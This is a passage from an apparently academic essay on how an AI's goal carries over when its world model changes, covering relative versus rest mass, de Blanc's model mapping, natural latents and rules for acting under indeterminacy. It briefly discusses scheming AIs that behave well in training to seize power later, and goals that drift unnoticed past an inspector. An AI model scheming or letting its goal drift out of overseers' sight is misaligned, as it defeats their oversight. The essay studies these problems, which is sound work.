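Learner-relative eligibility can change when the learner acquires new primitives, the basic terms in which it defines everything else. Suppose the learner starts with momentum *p* and speed *v* as primitives, because its instruments measure them. After learning about relativity, it replaces momentum with rest mass *m*. We can compare definitions by counting the quantities, numbers and operations in each, with speed measured as a fraction of the speed of light so that *c* drops out.

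| Primitives | Relativistic mass | Rest mass | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's, before: *p* and *v* | *p* ÷ *v* (3) | the limit of *p* ÷ *v* as *v* goes to 0 (6) | relativistic mass |
| The agent's, after: *m* and *v* | *m* ÷ √(1 − *v*²) (7) | *m* (1) | rest mass |
| The world's, throughout, if they are *m* and *v* | *m* ÷ √(1 − *v*²) (7) | *m* (1) | rest mass |

The agent's ranking reverses even though its designers have told it nothing new about what they want. The ranking also reverses if the agent keeps momentum as a primitive and adds rest mass, because relativistic mass still has length 3 but rest mass now has length 1.

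We could prevent the reversal by measuring length in the vocabulary the agent had when it got the goal. The target would then stay fixed, but it would be relativistic mass only because an early version of the agent thought in terms of momentum. If we use the agent's current vocabulary instead, the target benefits from what the agent learns, but every improvement in its concepts might move it. According to Arbital, we should expect an agent to improve its concepts by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers anything new about what they are made of.

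A reversal in the ranking affects the agent's behaviour only if something in the agent uses the ranking to carry its goal into the new model. Further training might do roughly this, since it favours whichever candidate the agent can represent more easily at the time.

### Acting on what is natural

Designers who prefer Lewis's standard could try to build it into the agent by giving it the goal of increasing whatever quantity is in fact the most natural of those that fit its old use of "mass". This is weak magnetism, so the agent has to find out what is natural. Lewis thought that fundamental physics was our best guide to the perfectly natural properties, but he refused to define them as the ones that physics describes. Physics can therefore be wrong about which properties are natural, and an agent that relied on the physics of 1850 would not have known that there were two kinds of mass.

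An agent can allow for such errors by dividing its confidence among theories. Suppose it is 80% confident that rest mass is the more natural quantity and 20% confident that relativistic mass is. Accelerating the contents to 0.6*c* then has an expected gain of 0.2 × 25% = 5%, while adding 10% more material gains 10% on either theory, so the agent should add the material. This calculation assumes that there is a fact about which quantity is more natural. If there isn't, the agent needs another way to choose among the remaining targets.

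The agent may also be unable to find evidence about which quantity is more natural. With the speed of light set to 1, relativistic mass is the same as energy, *E*, and rest mass is √(*E*² − *p*²). If energy and momentum are basic, the definition of relativistic mass has length 1 and that of rest mass has length 6. If rest mass and speed are basic, relativistic mass has length 7 and rest mass has length 1. The two ways of writing the theory make the same predictions, so no experiment can show which one starts from the right quantities. Physicists have a good reason to prefer rest mass, since all observers agree about it, but that is a different standard from length of definition, and Lewis would have to add it to his account.

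The agent's present categories may also split later. In Field's example from current physics, physicists generally believe that the fields in Einstein's theory of gravity make no physical sense at very small scales, but they don't yet know what to replace them with. Field thinks it reasonable to suspect that some of our own best terms are indeterminate for this reason. The philosopher Stephen Leeds allows that terms in earlier theories can be indeterminate, but denies that it makes sense to say this of our own.

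The sentence "'Mass' refers to mass" can be true even if the reference of "mass" is open, as can "'Billy' refers to Billy" if the reference of "Billy" is open. Field explains that in accepting the first sentence we tie "refers" to "mass", so any acceptable interpretation adjusts the two words together. Leeds's denial has some appeal because the sentence seems obviously and determinately true, but its truth doesn't settle which thing "mass" refers to. An agent could therefore describe its goal correctly in its own words, and sincerely report no uncertainty about it, even though the goal had two candidate targets.

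Arbital warns that the same problem can arise even if the agent asks its designers whenever its categories change, because it must also identify the designers. If it defined people as arrangements of indivisible atoms and then adopted a model containing only quantum fields, it might find nothing that fits its definition of the people it was supposed to consult.

### De Blanc's mapping between models

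De Blanc avoids the question of what is natural by comparing the old and new models directly. He uses simple models with a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe. At each step the agent makes a move, the model passes into a new state, and that state produces a signal that the agent observes. For each move *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the chance of passing from any state to any other. Another table, *A*, gives the chance of each signal in each state.

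In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The obvious translation of its goal is to stand at the right end of the longer corridor. He allows, as a stretch, that the goal might instead mean standing in the fourth cell from the left, which is now one step short of the end.

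The method looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. If *U* gives the value of each old state, then the value of a new state is the average of *U* over the old states that φ assigns to it. To find φ, the method also looks for a map ψ in the opposite direction, and requires each model to be able to stand in for the other:

1. Start with a state of the new model and translate it into the old one with φ.
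2. Use the old model to predict the result of a move.
3. Translate the result back with ψ and compare it with what the new model predicts.
4. Do the same in the other direction, and compare the models' predictions about signals as well.

In symbols, the maps should minimise

Σ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ),

where the sums run over all moves *x*, the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models, and *D* measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when they are the same.

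De Blanc searched for the best maps with a program that started from random values and made small improvements. It found several local optima, which no small change can improve, and he reports the best of ten runs. The ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one, and the cells next to them map to the corresponding old cells. The middle cell has no counterpart, and φ divides it almost evenly between the two old middle cells, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end therefore has a value of 1 and every other cell has a value of 0, so the agent goes to the right end.

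The even division matters for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left in the old corridor, the second cell in the new corridor would have a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of about 0.5. This is a numerical version of partial reference. But the 0.5 comes from the shapes of the two corridors and doesn't measure how much the designers would like the agent to stand in the middle.

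The method can also leave a goal completely undetermined, because de Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on labels. This is a small-scale version of Newman's objection to Russell. Suppose a button drops a diamond or a ruby into a sealed vault with equal probability, and no signal depends on which stone drops. The new model still has a state for each stone, but matching diamond with diamond scores exactly as well as matching diamond with ruby. The second map turns a goal of having diamonds in the vault into a goal of having rubies there, which will affect the agent's behaviour if it ever learns to control which stone drops.

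With mass, the target presumably depends on the agent's sensors, which the designers may have chosen for unrelated reasons. Suppose that in one state of the new model, 10 kilograms of material, measured at rest, circulates in a box at 0.6*c*. The old model could represent this as 10 kilograms or as 12.5. The 12.5 figure gives better predictions if the agent's main signal comes from a scale under the box, and the 10 figure does if it comes from a counter that registers each particle.

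De Blanc offers the method as a starting point and acknowledges that it is ad hoc, takes too much computation for large models, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible moves stay the same. It also requires both models in explicit form, which nobody has for a trained neural network.

Some pair of maps will also always have the lowest score, even if every pair is bad. Kuhn held that some statements of an older theory cannot be expressed at all in a language adequate to its successor. If he was right about a particular revision, the method would still return a translated goal. An agent using it ought to check how low the best score was, and stop if the old model was a poor substitute for the new one.

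### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which a concept in one model must also be available in any other model of a certain kind, including models nobody has thought of yet. They are not trying to find the best translation of a given goal. Their work gives a mathematical basis to part of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be observations of two parts of the world. A latent Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

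- Mediation: once we know Λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ tell us nothing more about each other. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

Their standard example is a gas that has reached equilibrium in a closed container. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the detailed states of two separate chunks of the gas. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk, so temperature is redundant. Once we know the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk tell us almost nothing about those in the other, so temperature also mediates. The speed of one molecule isn't redundant, because we can't work it out from the other chunk. A full description of both chunks mediates trivially but isn't redundant.

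The translation theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, with different latents, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. It assumes that they make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, that they divide the world into these two parts in the same way, and that both latents mediate. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever Λᴮ is, if and only if Λᴬ is natural.

We can see why a natural latent has this property by supposing that it didn't:

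1. Suppose that for some value of Λᴮ, Alice's latent could be either "hot" or "cold", with equal probability.
2. By redundancy, we can read Alice's latent off *X*₁, and we can also read it off *X*₂. The two readings always agree.
3. Since Λᴮ mediates, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once we know its value, so the two readings are independent too.
4. Two independent readings that are each "hot" half the time would disagree half the time, which contradicts step 2. So Λᴮ must settle whether Alice's latent is "hot" or "cold".

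The other half of the theorem is simpler. Bob can use *X*₁ as his latent, because once we know *X*₁, learning *X*₂ adds no information about it. If Alice's latent must be a function of any latent Bob might use, it must be a function of *X*₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of *X*₂, so it is redundant.

The result also holds approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell give a calculation for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000. The two batches usually give the same answer unless the bias is close to one half. Someone who has seen one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the other's answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that anyone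 who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

If Alice is an agent before a revision and Bob is the same agent afterwards, the theorem shows which parts of the agent's goal will survive the revision. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists use it in this way to check that their concepts will carry over into later theories. Newtonian mass is an example. Let *X*₁ be a record of how far an object stretches various springs, and *X*₂ a record of how it accelerates when known forces push it. Either record reveals the mass, and given the mass, the small errors in one are independent of those in the other. Any later theory that makes the same predictions about these records, and has a latent that explains why they are related, must contain enough information to recover mass.

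But the records concern slow objects, for which rest mass and relativistic mass are practically equal, so either could be the recovered quantity. The theorem doesn't apply to contents that move at 0.6*c*, because it assumes that the two theories make the same predictions, and Newton's and Einstein's differ at that speed. It therefore guarantees only that a goal survives in circumstances that the old model predicted correctly. When a category splits, the agent usually needs to know about circumstances that the old model got wrong.

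Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if both observations determine some common value and are otherwise unrelated. The structure of a crystal comes close to meeting this condition, but the total welfare of a population doesn't, because one person's life reveals little about how everyone else's is going. The theorem also doesn't cover any part of a goal that concerns things that affect none of the agent's observations, like the stone in the sealed vault.

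### Networks that go on changing

Both proposals treat a world model as something the agent writes down and can replace as a whole. In a neural network, concepts change when the weights change, and it may be unclear whether a state still represents what it used to.

Cappelen and Dever discuss a network that has learned to recognise photographs of Pacific black ducks. Its owners now want it to recognise eiders, a different kind of duck. They give a description of an eider's typical colouring to a second program, which adjusts the network's weights without training it on photographs of eiders. The new network reliably, though not always, picks out eiders. Cappelen and Dever ask whether its reports are about eiders. On a causal theory like Kripke's, the answer depends on whether passing on a concept in this way preserves reference, since the network's only link to eiders is through someone's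 description.

They also imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training, until its outputs contradict many of the labels it was trained on. It might have become better at detecting cancer than the people who labelled the cases. "Cancer" might turn out to lump together different conditions, and the detector might now be tracking a medically sounder category. Or it might have drifted to some feature of blood chemistry that interests nobody. It is clearly still detecting cancer only in the first case. The second case is like that of the agent that learns about relativity, and the third is a change of target that no one would endorse.

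Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many such questions have no answer until speakers get used to these systems and decide on one. This may be right about what we should call the detector's reports. It is less helpful with goals, because speakers' decisions don't change what an agent does.

Evidence about whether learned concepts persist comes mainly from comparing language models before and after further training. In *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a single dictionary of features to compare Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, before and after it was trained to be a chat assistant. With the standard method, many features seemed to exist only in the chat version, but the researchers showed that both versions often had the concept. After they corrected the method, some features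 were still specific to the chat version, including several connected with refusing requests.

The experiments on insecure code fit this picture, because that training seems mainly to have made existing features, like the "toxic persona", more active.

This is mildly reassuring for designers who want to find a diamond concept once and keep track of it. But this kind of further training is short compared with a model's original training, and it mostly changes the model's behaviour rather than its basic picture of the world. A feature can also persist while its role changes. If an agent's "diamond" feature still responds to the same stones after an update, but its planning now relies on a neighbouring feature for hard, clear stones, an inspector who checked only the first feature would miss the change.

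## Acting on a goal with more than one admissible target

After learning about relativity, an agent whose goal is to increase the "mass" in a box may find that nothing settles which of two quantities the goal concerns. It still has to act, and what it should do depends partly on how much the two quantities differ and partly on a rule for acting when they do.

### Goals that are definitely met

Supervaluation is a standard way of reasoning with terms whose reference is open. An interpretation is admissible if no fact rules it out. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on all admissible interpretations, definitely false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise indeterminate. A goal is definitely met if it is met on all of them. Suppose it is open whether "diamond" covers carbon-14, and the goal is to have a diamond. A crystal of carbon-12 definitely satisfies the goal, a ruby definitely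 doesn't, and it is indeterminate whether a crystal of carbon-14 does.

Each interpretation covers the whole language at once, so a sentence can be definitely true even when its parts are indeterminate. For example, "This carbon-14 crystal is a diamond or it isn't" is true on every interpretation, although neither half is true on all of them. Similarly, a permutation reinterprets the words together in a way that preserves the truth condition of "A diamond is in the safe". The goal of making that sentence true can therefore be definitely met even if there is no fact about what "diamond" refers to.

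Sometimes an agent can avoid the disputed cases. If carbon-12 costs no more than carbon-14, the agent should use carbon-12, which is better on one reading and no worse on the other.

### What radical indeterminacy costs

Williams (2007), in *The price of inscrutability*, asks what goes wrong if we accept that there is no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. He calls this extreme inscrutability, which Davidson accepted. Moderate inscrutability leaves only a few similar candidate referents, such as rabbits and rabbit stages.

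Williams finds the quick objections to the extreme view weak. Many people find the view unbelievable, but philosophers have defended other unbelievable views, and disbelief alone doesn't refute them. The view may also seem to undermine its own argument, which seems to need an intended interpretation to permute. But the argument needs only the claim that for any interpretation that fits, a permuted one fits too. A more promising objection is that understanding a word requires a belief about what it refers to, and if the extreme view were true, that belief would have no definite content. However, that account of understanding is controversial.

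His own objection is about reasoning:

1. Take two permuted interpretations that agree on the truth condition of every sentence. "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal on the first and to the Great Wall of China on the second.
2. Construct a third interpretation that matches the first until noon and the second afterwards. It gives every sentence the right truth condition at every moment, so it fits as well as the other two.
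3. There is therefore no fact about whether "Billy" refers to the same thing at one o'clock as it did at eleven.
4. Reasoning takes time, and a valid form of argument guarantees only that if the premises are true at a given moment, so is the conclusion at that moment. Someone who says "It is now exactly noon" and repeats it a second later may go from a truth to a falsehood, although repetition is a valid form. To rely on validity, we need our words to keep their reference from premise to conclusion.
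5. If it is never definite that they do, no actual piece of reasoning is definitely in good logical standing.

Williams concludes that this consequence is unacceptable. But it affects our explanation of why reasoning is good, not the results of reasoning. The third interpretation gives each sentence its ordinary truth condition at every moment, so it never turns a good inference into one that leads from truth to falsehood. Williams considers whether this kind of reliability is enough, and answers that we also reason from suppositions, as when we assume *P*, derive *Q* and conclude "If *P*, then *Q*". That conclusion is safe when the derivation is logically valid, but not always when it is merely reliable. This is a fair point about logic, but an agent with permuted reference would still reach the same beliefs and do the same things.

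Moderate inscrutability need not have this consequence. Even if there is no fact about whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to their stages, there may be a definite fact that it doesn't switch between them. Williams suggests applying Lewis's naturalness constraint to a word's whole pattern of reference across occasions, which would count against switching. This stability matters a great deal when the readings of a goal have different truth conditions. An agent that switched between reading "mass" as rest mass and as relativistic mass might undo its own earlier work.

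### Three rules for one choice

Suppose that the contents of the agent's box are already circulating at 0.6 times the speed of light. On reading A, the goal is to increase their relativistic mass, and on reading B, to increase the sum of their rest masses. The agent can do one of three things:

- X: speed the contents up to about 0.69 times the speed of light;
- Y: add 4% more material, moving at the present speed;
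- Z: add 9% more material and slow everything down until the relativistic mass is back where it started.

If each percentage point of increase is worth 1, the results are as follows.

| Action | Worth on A | Worth on B | Average | Worst case | Best on some reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | yes, on A |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | no |
| Z | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 | yes, on B |

An agent that gives the readings equal weight does X, while one that chooses the action with the best worst case does Y. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) explores a third rule, which permits any action that is best on at least one admissible reading. This rule permits X and Z but forbids Y.

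No choice of weights would favour Y either. If A has weight *p*, X is worth 10*p* and Z is worth 9(1 − *p*), and the larger of these is always at least 90/19, or about 4.7. A lottery that selected X with probability 9/19 and Z otherwise would also average about 4.7 on both readings. The only reason to prefer Y is that its result is guaranteed, whereas the lottery's 4.7 is only an average.

Williams's main example is a man called Alpha, who cares only about himself. He is about to enter a machine that will change him so much that there is no fact about whether Omega, the person who comes out, is Alpha. For a small payment now, Alpha can make Omega rich. Paying is the best option only if Omega is Alpha. Williams's rule permits Alpha either to pay or to keep the money. Williams adds that Alpha should choose at random, giving each option a probability that matches the share of admissible interpretations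 favouring it.

In the box example, the agent may pick X or Z for no reason, but may not toss a coin to decide between them. The coin toss is worth 5 on A and 4.5 on B, so it isn't best on either reading. Williams accepts this result, though he finds it puzzling as well as intriguing.

The rule also needs a restriction on sequences of choices. Suppose the agent buys an accelerator to do X, because that is best on A. The next day it sells the accelerator back at half price, because the machine is useless on B. Each step is best on some reading, but together they lose money and achieve nothing on either reading. Williams proposes that the agent drop a reading once it has done something that was not best on that reading. After buying the accelerator, the agent must therefore keep acting as if A were correct.

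Adam Elga found a further difficulty. Suppose the agent can earn 1 extra by waiting five minutes before it chooses between X and Z. If it expects to choose at random then, waiting is worth 6 on A and 5.5 on B. Doing X now is worth more on A, and doing Z now is worth more on B, so the rule forbids waiting. Yet whichever of the two the agent chose now, it would have done better to wait and then make the same choice. One of Williams's solutions is to judge waiting on each reading by assuming the agent will later do what is best on that reading. Waiting is then worth 11 on A and 10 on B.

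Under these repairs, an earlier arbitrary choice limits what an agent may do later. Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, objects to Williams's theory and proposes alternatives. She defends the view that no norm of rationality essentially concerns how a person's states at different times fit together. A binding choice also has a practical drawback for an AI, because the agent would commit itself arbitrarily to one reading of its goal when its designers might have had a preference.

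### Weights without a fact to be uncertain about

Equal weighting treats the two readings like two possible results of a coin toss. But someone who knows that there is no fact about which quantity "mass" refers to can't learn the answer by waiting, as they could with a coin. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017) compares three ways of handling this kind of indeterminacy.

One way is to say that there is a fact after all. On Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness, every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can know, and weights are ordinary probabilities about where it lies. Williamson says we can't know the boundary because it would have been elsewhere if people had used the word slightly differently. Williams doubts that this works for moral words. Suppose two communities both use "permissible" to guide action and assign blame, but one judges acts by their consequences and the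 other by Kant's moral principle. They seem to disagree about what is permissible rather than to be talking about different things. If so, the reference of "permissible" doesn't shift easily with usage, and Williamson's explanation fails for it. That would be a problem for a goal stated in moral terms, but not for one about mass.

Another way is to let truth come in degrees. Williams imagines a bowerbird that values the number of blue objects around it and can add either one blue object or two borderline ones. If each borderline object is blue to degree 0.6, the pair adds 1.2 and is the better choice. At 0.4, the pair adds only 0.8. Other theories of borderline cases give different answers. If it is not true that the borderline objects are blue, and the bird counts only things of which "blue" is true, the pair adds nothing.

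This suggests that designers could avoid the problem by telling an agent to count only what is definitely diamond. The agent would then ignore carbon-14 without having to choose a reading of "diamond". But that would be a new goal, and "definitely" may have borderline cases too.

The third way is Williams's own rule, on which the agent has to make up its mind. This rule has an advantage when values conflict. Williams treats such conflicts as a kind of indeterminacy in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*. Suppose someone can give a bag of goods to a charity for the arts or to one for the homeless, and nothing settles which matters more. If weights made the two options exactly equal, one extra penny for the arts should decide the matter, but Ruth Chang points out that the choice stays as hard as before. Williams's rule explains this, because a penny doesn't change which option is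 best on each reading.

But his rule also forbids compromises that look sensible. In another of his examples, a patient is borderline between life and death. Expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. A cheap, mediocre treatment isn't best in either case, so the rule excludes it, although a doctor who was merely uncertain whether the patient was alive might reasonably choose it.

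An AI often has a better source of weights. Even if nothing settles what its goal term refers to, there may be a fact about which reading its designers would choose if someone explained the difference. The AI can look for evidence about that fact, and its weights then express ordinary uncertainty about the designers' answer rather than about what the term refers to. This fails only where the designers have no stable answer, for instance because their answer depends on how the question is worded.

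### Cautious agents

The rules also differ about whether the agent should ask its designers to choose a reading. Suppose asking lowers the value of the outcome by 1, and the agent then does what is best on the reading they choose. If they are equally likely to choose either reading, asking is worth 8.5 on average by the standard of the reading they choose, compared with 5 for doing X at once. The worst result of asking is 8, compared with 4 for Y. But asking is not the best option on either reading taken by itself, since the agent could get 10 on A by doing X at once and 9 on B by doing Z at once. Williams's rule therefore forbids asking. An agent has a reason to consult its designers only if it treats their answer as relevant to what its goal is.

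Stuart Armstrong's essay *Model Splintering* (2020) is about agents whose categories stop being well defined when they move from one imperfect model of the world to another. He proposes that an agent should detect when the features its reward depends on are no longer correlated as they were, and then ask for guidance or act more conservatively. The essay sets out a research programme and doesn't report experiments.

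*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), an earlier paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the reward that designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted in the environments they had in mind. In one experiment, the designers had considered maps with grass and dirt but no lava, so the reward they wrote fit many possible intentions, each with a different value for lava. When lava appeared, an agent that planned for the worst of these possibilities went around it, while an agent that took the written reward literally did not avoid it.

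Planning for the worst case requires a common zero point across readings. Adding 100 to every value on reading B would leave the agent's preferences on B unchanged, but the worst case of every action would then come from A, and the agent would do X instead of Y. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to choose a baseline for this reason. Even a cautious agent also needs a standard of eligibility to exclude strange readings, such as ones like quus. If every reading that fits the training data were admissible, almost any action would be terrible on some of them, and the agent could do nothing.

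Later work on what Armstrong calls concept extrapolation tries to generate a short list automatically. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), by Oliver Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, addresses cases where two concepts fit all the labelled examples. Its method trains a set of classifiers to agree on those examples but confidently disagree on some new, unlabelled ones. The researchers report that it matched or outperformed existing methods on a range of benchmarks of this kind, and was competitive on a test of detecting tampering with a system's measurements.

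In these experiments, the data underdetermined the concept, but the experimenters knew which one they wanted. The results show, as Armstrong's earlier CoinRun experiment did, that a system can sometimes find the readings worth asking about. The method can't choose between readings if the designers have no preference, and it can't reveal a difference that doesn't appear in any of the unlabelled examples.

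### Whether there are goals to interpret

Some researchers would reject the question of which reading is correct. In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise an argument that training is likely to produce schemers, AIs that behave well in training only to gain power later. The argument is that far more possible goals would give an AI a reason to scheme than would make it do what its designers want. Belrose and Pope object to treating a goal as a separate thing inside the AI that training selects from a large space of possibilities, a view they call goal realism. They prefer goal reductionism, on which statements about an AI's goals summarise facts about its behaviour, including what it would do in other circumstances.

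*The AI is the model* takes a similar view of people. An AI's most accurate model of the world might contain only atoms, with no people who want things. To say that Charlie wants to go to the gym, the AI needs a more abstract model that includes Charlie, going and gyms, and no level of abstraction is uniquely correct. The essay adds that a complete list of what Charlie values, covering every possible history of the world, would be too big to construct or use. An AI would have to keep consulting its abstract model of him as it planned, so its values would not be a separate part that someone could remove and inspect.

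If this is right, we should expect several descriptions of a system's goals to fit equally well, as several pairs of planner and reward fitted the same behaviour. But there is still a fact about what the system will do. Given its weights and inputs, the agent with the box will speed up the contents or it won't (or it will do so with a definite probability). The CoinRun agent ran past the coin whether or not "going right" was really its goal. A reductionist can therefore take the possibility of dangerous behaviour as seriously as a realist does, and can restate the argument about schemers without mentioning goals. The restated argument would ask how many of the networks that behave well in training would seize power given the chance, and how likely training is to produce such networks. Belrose and Pope may still be right that counting goals is a poor way to answer those questions.

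The dispute over realism matters more for prediction. If an agent has a distinct internal state that determines what it plans for, an inspector who identifies that state can predict the agent's behaviour in many new situations. If the behaviour comes from a collection of separate habits, the inspector has to test each kind of situation separately.

How an agent handles indeterminacy is part of how it works. Two agents could have goals that are open between A and B in exactly the same way, and one might speed up the contents of its box while the other stopped to ask. An inspector could find out what each agent would do without settling what "mass" refers to in either one's goal.
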